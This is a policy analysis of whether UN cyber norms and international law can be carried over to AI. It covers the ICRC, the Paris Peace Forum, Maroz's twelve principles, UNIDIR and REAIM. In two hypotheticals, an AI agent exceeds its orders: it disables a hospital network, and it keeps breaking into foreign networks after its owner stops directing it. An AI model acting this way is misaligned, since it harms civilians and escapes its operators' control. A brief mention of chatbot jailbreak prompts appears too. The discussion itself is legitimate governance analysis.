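The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, focused on harm that involves no physical damage. Its statement to the meeting, *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), urges states to agree on how humanitarian law limits such harm, including the destruction of civilian data. The ICRC also circulated a working paper, *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), which describes operations that cut off electricity to hundreds of thousands of people.

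In the same paper, the ICRC reports that some AI tools can now carry out complex tasks at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance and finding vulnerabilities to causing the damage. Both states and civilian hackers are adopting these tools, it says. The ICRC has no doubt that humanitarian law covers these operations in armed conflict, but it asks states to consider whether existing law provides enough safeguards against increasingly autonomous systems, or whether "additional limits are needed".

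### The same sentence for military AI

In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the General Assembly adopted its own version of the cyber experts' 2013 sentence on international law, this time for AI in the military domain. The UN uses that term for all military uses of AI, including those outside weapons. The Assembly affirmed that international law, including the Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, "applies to matters governed by it" that occur "throughout all stages of the life cycle of artificial intelligence" in this domain.

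The Assembly named humanitarian law from the start in its resolution on military AI, whereas the cyber experts did not do so until 2021. But the resolution had less agreement behind it. The 2013 cyber experts, including those from Russia, China and the United States, agreed by consensus that international law applies. The Assembly adopted its resolution by a vote, with Russia and North Korea against.

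The clause also applies international law only to "matters governed by it", which limits how far the reference to a life cycle extends the law. A life cycle begins with research and design, well before anyone uses a system, so the clause seems to cover development. But if no rule already governs how a laboratory trains a model, the clause does not create one.

Governments continued the discussion in informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Such exchanges let delegations compare views without negotiating an agreed text, so they were not equivalent to the consensus the cyber experts reached in 2013.

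### Using an AI system and developing one

The Paris Peace Forum, which brings together governments, companies and civil society groups, argues that the agreement on international law would extend easily to AI as long as the discussion is about how states use it. This is right in many cases. If an intelligence service orders an AI agent to shut down a foreign power station, the state is responsible for the operation just as it would be if an officer had typed the commands, because the service is part of the state. None of the legal paragraphs from 2013 to 2021 depends on how an attacker's software works.

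The disagreements carry over too, however. The involvement of an AI system makes it no clearer whether the shutdown is a use of force or what the victim may do about it. "Readily" is therefore accurate for the general statement that international law applies, but much less so for how the law applies in a particular case.

Unpredictable behaviour makes even the use of AI harder to judge. Suppose the service told the agent only to copy files from a health ministry, but the agent also disabled a hospital network. The state would still find it hard to deny responsibility, because it chose to use the tool and a state is generally responsible for its agencies even when they exceed their instructions. But a state is responsible only if it broke a rule, and some rules depend on what people expected or intended. Under the rule of proportionality in armed conflict, an attacker must weigh the civilian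 harm it may expect against the military advantage it anticipates. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen that the hospital network would fail, the attack might comply with that rule even if patients died.

A lawyer could answer that using such an unpredictable system was itself the breach, because humanitarian law also requires all feasible precautions. This is a good answer, but it shifts the inquiry from the operation to what the state knew about the system beforehand, including how its developers tested it, which failures they found, and whether anyone told the operators. The discussion then covers the system's development as well as its use.

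International law has few rules on developing or acquiring military AI. The main one is Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful. The United States, India and Israel are not parties to the protocol, although the American military reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The review is also based on a weapon's expected use, and it does not clearly cover a general-purpose model that a company trains for civilian customers and an army later adapts.

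International law is even harder to apply to private development, because a company's conduct does not normally count as its government's unless the government directs or controls it. If a company releases a model that criminals in another country use to attack hospitals, it may be that no state has used the model. One could still argue that the company's government failed to exercise due diligence, but the cyber experts described that duty with the word "should".

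States have sometimes controlled the development of a technology through specific treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both ban developing the weapons. A government that wanted comparable limits on developing AI would have to negotiate them, because it could not derive them from an agreement that existing law applies.

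## Proposals to carry the cyber norms over to AI

A treaty on developing AI would take years to negotiate, if enough governments wanted one. Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 would build on the cyber framework instead. The Paris Peace Forum would reuse the forums and working relationships of cyber policy to counter people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. Nataliya Maroz, an associate professor at the Belarusian State University, rewrites the norms and extends them to every kind of AI system, from design to retirement. UNIDIR considers adapting the norms to military uses of AI.

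### The Paris Peace Forum's blueprint

The Forum published its proposal, *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025) by Rice and Lindsey Curtet, for the AI summit in Paris that February. It covers "adversarial use", meaning the use of AI for cyberattacks, fraud, mass manipulation or the design of toxic agents. It leaves out malfunctioning systems and AI's broader effects on society. The paper uses "adversarial" rather than the more common "malicious" because intent is hard to establish, but it still limits the category to deliberate harm, which also requires establishing intent.

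They list four achievements of cyber policy to build on. Rival states kept talking until they reached consensus, and they agreed that international law applies. Companies, researchers and civil society gained a larger role. Smaller groups also formed to work on practical tasks. These include the 68-member International Counter Ransomware Initiative and an INTERPOL centre that has issued more than 800 reports to police in over 150 countries since 2017. The smaller groups have the most concrete results, but the UN expert groups contributed little to their work. Rice and Lindsey Curtet present this kind of work as an example of norm (d) in practice, although police forces were cooperating against cybercrime well before 2015.

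The four weaknesses are slow negotiations, difficulty in ranking threats, overlapping rules and standards, and poor enforcement. AI governance already has some of the same problems. A UN advisory body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

To decide when AI needs new rules, the authors propose a five-step test:

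1. Check whether the AI-driven cyber risk falls within the scope of existing cybersecurity frameworks.
2. Assess whether those frameworks deal with it effectively in all its dimensions.
3. Identify the gaps, and see whether extra measures or changes to the frameworks could fill them.
4. Compare the costs of adapting what exists with the costs of building something new.
5. Choose, and plan how to carry out the decision.

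Suppose an AI agent keeps breaking into foreign networks after its owner has stopped giving it orders. The cyber framework clearly covers intrusions. Norm (c) applies to a government that knows the agent is running on its territory, but the 2021 guidance does not explain what to do about an agent whose owner did not choose its targets. States could add that guidance through the Global Mechanism, probably more easily than they could create a new forum. The test works reasonably well here. But the paper calls its method tentative and does not define how well an existing framework must perform to pass the second step, so two governments could apply the test to the same risk and reach opposite answers.

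Their factual premise also became outdated quickly. In February 2025 they judged that AI made cyberattacks faster, more frequent and more accessible to less skilled attackers, without changing their basic nature. They relied partly on reports from Google and OpenAI, whose analysts had found attackers using chatbots mainly for research, troubleshooting and writing. That November, the AI company Anthropic disclosed the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by an AI system. Rice and Lindsey Curtet did warn that highly autonomous agents would require a fresh look at what responsible behaviour means, because harm might come from "unintended or emergent behaviors".

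Microsoft and two security companies, Trend Micro and WithSecure, funded the work and contributed staff time. Some of the recommendations suit these companies, such as more investment in AI for cyber defence and more attention to the people who misuse AI models, as well as to the developers. Other recommendations would burden AI developers. The paper calls on them to disclose how people misuse their models, and it favours mandatory reporting.

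The consultation behind the report is weak evidence for its conclusions. It drew 50 respondents from 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America, and the government respondents were mainly diplomats. The Forum recruited them from its own cybersecurity community, which was likely to find lessons for AI in cyber policy.

### Maroz's twelve principles

In *Principles of Responsible State Behavior with Respect to Activities within the Lifecycle* (2026), Maroz argues that a treaty is premature because the risks of AI are still too uncertain. She proposes voluntary principles as a possible step towards one. She argues that the cyber reports apply partly to AI but do not specifically address disinformation, autonomous agents, attacks on peacekeepers, an AI arms race or the combination of AI with weapons of mass destruction. Her draft principles fill some of these gaps and adapt most of the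 eleven norms.

| Principle | What states should do | Closest cyber norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Let the UN lead on AI rules, and give all states fair access to AI for development | (a), loosely |
| 2 | Respect the UN Charter and humanitarian law; avoid AI-enabled war propaganda and interference; keep AI apart from nuclear weapons; curb malicious models | (i), in part |
| 3 | Respect human rights, and protect people from abuses by companies | (e) |
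| 4 | Settle disputes peacefully; weigh all the information after an incident; impose no unilateral coercive measures on peaceful AI activities | (b) |
| 5 | Not knowingly allow wrongful acts from their territory; not intentionally damage critical infrastructure | (c) and (f) |
| 6 | Make AI systems under their jurisdiction safe; ban those with unacceptable risks; protect their own critical infrastructure | (g) |
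| 7 | Not use AI to falsify history or undermine international law | none |
| 8 | Prevent significant environmental harm from AI | none |
| 9 | Help a state whose critical infrastructure suffers harm from AI | (h) |
| 10 | Encourage reporting of AI vulnerabilities, and share remedies | (j) |
| 11 | Cooperate against terrorist and criminal uses of AI | (d) |
| 12 | Bear responsibility for breaches of international law involving AI | none |

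Only norm (k), which protects emergency response teams, has no counterpart. This omission is strange because a country recovering from an AI-enabled attack would still need those teams.

Maroz calls the draft principles non-binding, yet she writes that states "shall" do many of the things on the list, a word that UN drafters normally keep for legal duties. The 2015 experts wrote "should" throughout their eleven norms. Under principle 6, states would ban any AI system with a high risk to international peace and security, but Maroz does not say who would judge the risk, and rival armies would probably judge it differently.

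Principle 4 would cause a different problem, because China could argue that its phrase "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN term for sanctions that the Security Council has not approved, covers American export controls on advanced chips. The 2015 experts reached agreement partly by leaving such disputes out of the norms. A group negotiating Maroz's text would have to deal with this one at the start.

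### Military AI and confidence-building

UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (September 2026) is the proposal closest to current UN diplomacy. It examines what future talks on military AI can learn from ICT security, and highlights areas of convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Its scope is narrower than Maroz's, which also includes civilian AI.

UNIDIR had already worked on confidence-building. In a 2023 study, Ioana Puscas distinguished AI's own vulnerabilities and potential for misuse from its wider strategic effects. Her 2024 follow-up, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, considers such measures from a multilateral perspective. Rice and Lindsey Curtet cite the 2024 study when they report a familiar complaint about the cyber measures, that diplomats have mostly repackaged what technical teams were already doing.

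A contact directory for AI incidents could be modelled on the cyber directory. If a navigation fault sent an army's AI-guided drone across a border, the army could call a named contact on the other side and explain within minutes that it had not ordered the flight. The neighbour's commanders might not believe the explanation, but they would have heard it before deciding whether to shoot. Contact lists are easier to extend to AI accidents than a norm against attacks is, because a call is useful even when nobody intended the incident.

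NPSGlobal's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* argues that cooperation on military AI can reduce secrecy and surprise between states that do not trust one another. It also predicts that the urgent task for most states will be buying or licensing military AI rather than developing advanced systems. These states would need staff who can evaluate a product, supervise its use and take it out of service. Training them could start before governments agree on any norms.

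### Norm (j): more flaws than anyone can fix

How well a norm carries over to AI depends on what it requires. Norms (j) and (f) are a useful contrast, though the examples used here to illustrate them don't come from any of the three proposals.

Norm (j), on reporting security flaws, needs little rewriting for AI. Maroz changes "ICT vulnerabilities" to "AI vulnerabilities" and the sentence still makes sense. Usually, someone who finds a flaw privately tells the software's maintainers, gives them time to fix it and then publishes the details. The same process works when an AI system finds the flaw.

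However, AI can find flaws faster than maintainers fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. By November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. A government could follow norm (j) perfectly and encourage every one of those reports, yet most of the flaws could remain open. Someone still has to check each report and write a fix, and volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software. An attacker with a similar AI model may find the same flaws before they are fixed. An AI version of the norm would therefore need to cover help for maintainers as well as encouragement for reporting.

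Flaws in AI models themselves are harder to handle. If a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules, the developer can block that prompt, but a reworded version may still work. If the developer has released the model for download, it cannot recall the copies. Norm (j) refers to "available remedies", but some of these flaws have no good remedy, and publishing their details could help attackers more than defenders.

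### Norm (f): damage without an attacker

Norm (f) covers intentional damage to critical infrastructure that a state causes or knowingly supports. Maroz's principle 5 keeps the word "intentionally", so it would not cover accidental damage by an AI system. For example, an electricity company might buy an AI system from a foreign supplier to balance its grid, and the system might misjudge demand and cut off a city. The result would resemble the Ukrainian blackout of 2015, but no government would have ordered it and nobody would have intended it.

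Maroz's principle 9 would work better because it refers to "any harm" from activities in an AI system's life cycle, whereas the 2015 experts wrote norm (h) for states suffering "malicious ICT acts". The affected state could ask the supplier's government for help without accusing anyone of an attack.

A company's training run is even further from what norm (f) covers. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that is very good at breaking into the control systems of water plants. The training damages no plant, the company's purpose is commercial, and its government may not know what the model can do. If criminals later use the model to shut down a water plant, norm (f) applies only if a state was behind them. A state laboratory that trained a model specifically to attack water plants would come closer, because it would intend the model for attacks. But the training would still have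 damaged nothing, like code that a state has planted in a foreign grid but not yet used.

Negotiators would have to write a different kind of norm to cover training runs. Under such a norm, governments might be expected to require companies to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before release. Negotiators would then have to settle which models to test, who runs the tests and what result should stop a release. Maroz's principle 6 is a step towards such a norm because it calls on states to identify, assess and reduce risks, but it leaves those questions open. A government can comply with norm (f) by leaving other countries' power grids alone, but it would need laws, inspectors and access to companies' laboratories to comply with a norm on training runs.

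### Private companies and public promises

The cyber norms are promises between governments, but companies build the most capable AI systems. Supporters of the cyber model can reply that companies also own most of the world's digital infrastructure, and that the norms on supply chains and security flaws already depend on governments persuading or regulating those companies. Maroz applies the same idea to AI in principles 3 and 6.

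The reply is correct but incomplete, because the restraints in the cyber norms were aimed mainly at states and the groups they support or tolerate. Companies appeared mostly as owners of the systems to protect, but they make some of the most important decisions about AI. UNIDIR's *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026) notes that companies' design choices shape military AI long before anyone deploys it.

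To address this, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are developing voluntary guidelines for companies, described in UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*. They launched the project at the 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which drew 1,200 participants and more than 80 delegations, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. The guidelines will cover the industry's work from design and testing to support after deployment. Contributors include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation.

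Contributing to the guidelines does not commit a company to anything or imply that it endorses them. Some contributors have asked UNIDIR not to name them, although the project is meant to increase accountability. The guidelines could still affect companies through procurement, because one of their aims is to show governments how to buy responsibly. A defence ministry could copy a voluntary testing standard into a contract, and the supplier would then have a legal duty to meet it. Small states with few suppliers to choose from would have less power to insist on such terms. The guidelines also would not reach a company that sells only to civilians.

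REAIM's summit text, *Pathways to Action* (2026), assigns responsibility for military AI to "States and individuals (rather than machines and algorithms)". This wording would stop a government from blaming its software, but it does not mention companies.

### Checking who complies

No outside body checks whether states follow the cyber norms, and compliance with AI norms may be even harder to check. Unlike an attack on a power grid, which causes a blackout that investigators can examine, a dangerous model may leave no visible trace until someone uses it.

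Rice and Lindsey Curtet answer that developers can see a good deal of misuse. Companies that run their models on their own servers can study suspicious requests, and some have linked activity to particular hacking groups before any harm occurred. Victims of cyberattacks rarely get such early evidence, so in this respect AI is easier to monitor than older hacking tools.

This answer covers only part of the problem. Developers cannot monitor people who download a model and run it privately, nor can outside analysts monitor an army that has built its own. The evidence also comes from companies with commercial reasons to disclose some cases and not others. Misuse reports also don't cover how a company trained or tested its model. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General proposed an independent body to hold states accountable for malicious cyber activity, but states did not include one in the Global Mechanism.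 They would probably resist inspections of their military AI at least as strongly.

### Slow consensus and reluctant powers

The second OEWG finished 21 years after the cyber talks began, and RUSI notes that its final report added little new because states did not wish to go further. AI developers release new models every few months, so negotiators working at that pace could agree on rules for systems that nobody uses any more.

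One reply is that a well-written norm does not need to mention the technology. Norm (f) is as easy to understand in 2026 as it was in 2015, whatever software an attacker uses. Rice and Lindsey Curtet also argue that governments should fit the size of the forum to the problem, since two states or twenty can often move faster than 193. One academic in their consultation wanted expiry dates and compulsory reviews in any regulation. These are sensible ways to save time. However, Pawlak points out that agreeing on the cyber norms does not by itself improve security, and putting a norm into practice also takes time.

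The bigger obstacle may be that the leading powers do not want limits. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* predicts that UN efforts and smaller coalitions will have limited effect while the main AI cyber powers resist meaningful constraints. The United States and China both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites one commentator who says China finds phrases such as "responsible use" vague and fears that the rules would lock in early leaders' advantage. Russia makes a similar complaint about the cyber norms.

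Both countries accepted the cyber norms despite their rivalry, so the refusal need not be permanent, but AI does not yet have an understanding comparable to the one Washington and Moscow reached in 2015. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the first informal UN exchanges on military AI, held in June 2026, as a possible route to a single permanent forum, but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make such a forum difficult to establish.

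### Whether AI fits the categories

The cyber experts dealt with networks, attacks on them, and the states responsible, a more definite subject than AI. In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) argue that norms for military AI are hard to develop partly because AI is an all-purpose technology, each application draws on many different inputs, and the chain of people and organisations involved is long and varied. One model might help a soldier translate a document, choose a target and write malicious code. A norm broad enough to cover all three uses would give little guidance on any of them.

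Proposals usually address one part of the subject at a time. The Paris Peace Forum begins with cyberattacks and suggests that its test could later be applied to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. UNIDIR keeps to the military domain. A narrower scope lets negotiators deal with familiar kinds of harm, and officials who already know the field can do much of the work. Maroz covers nearly everything. The drawback is that her draft puts nuclear weapons, environmental damage and the falsification of history into one set of principles.

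Dividing AI by use also has a drawback. The same model could come up in the cyber forum because it finds security flaws, in a biological weapons forum because it answers questions about pathogens, and in military talks because an army has bought it. Each forum could ask how people use the model, but none would clearly be in charge of the decision to train it.
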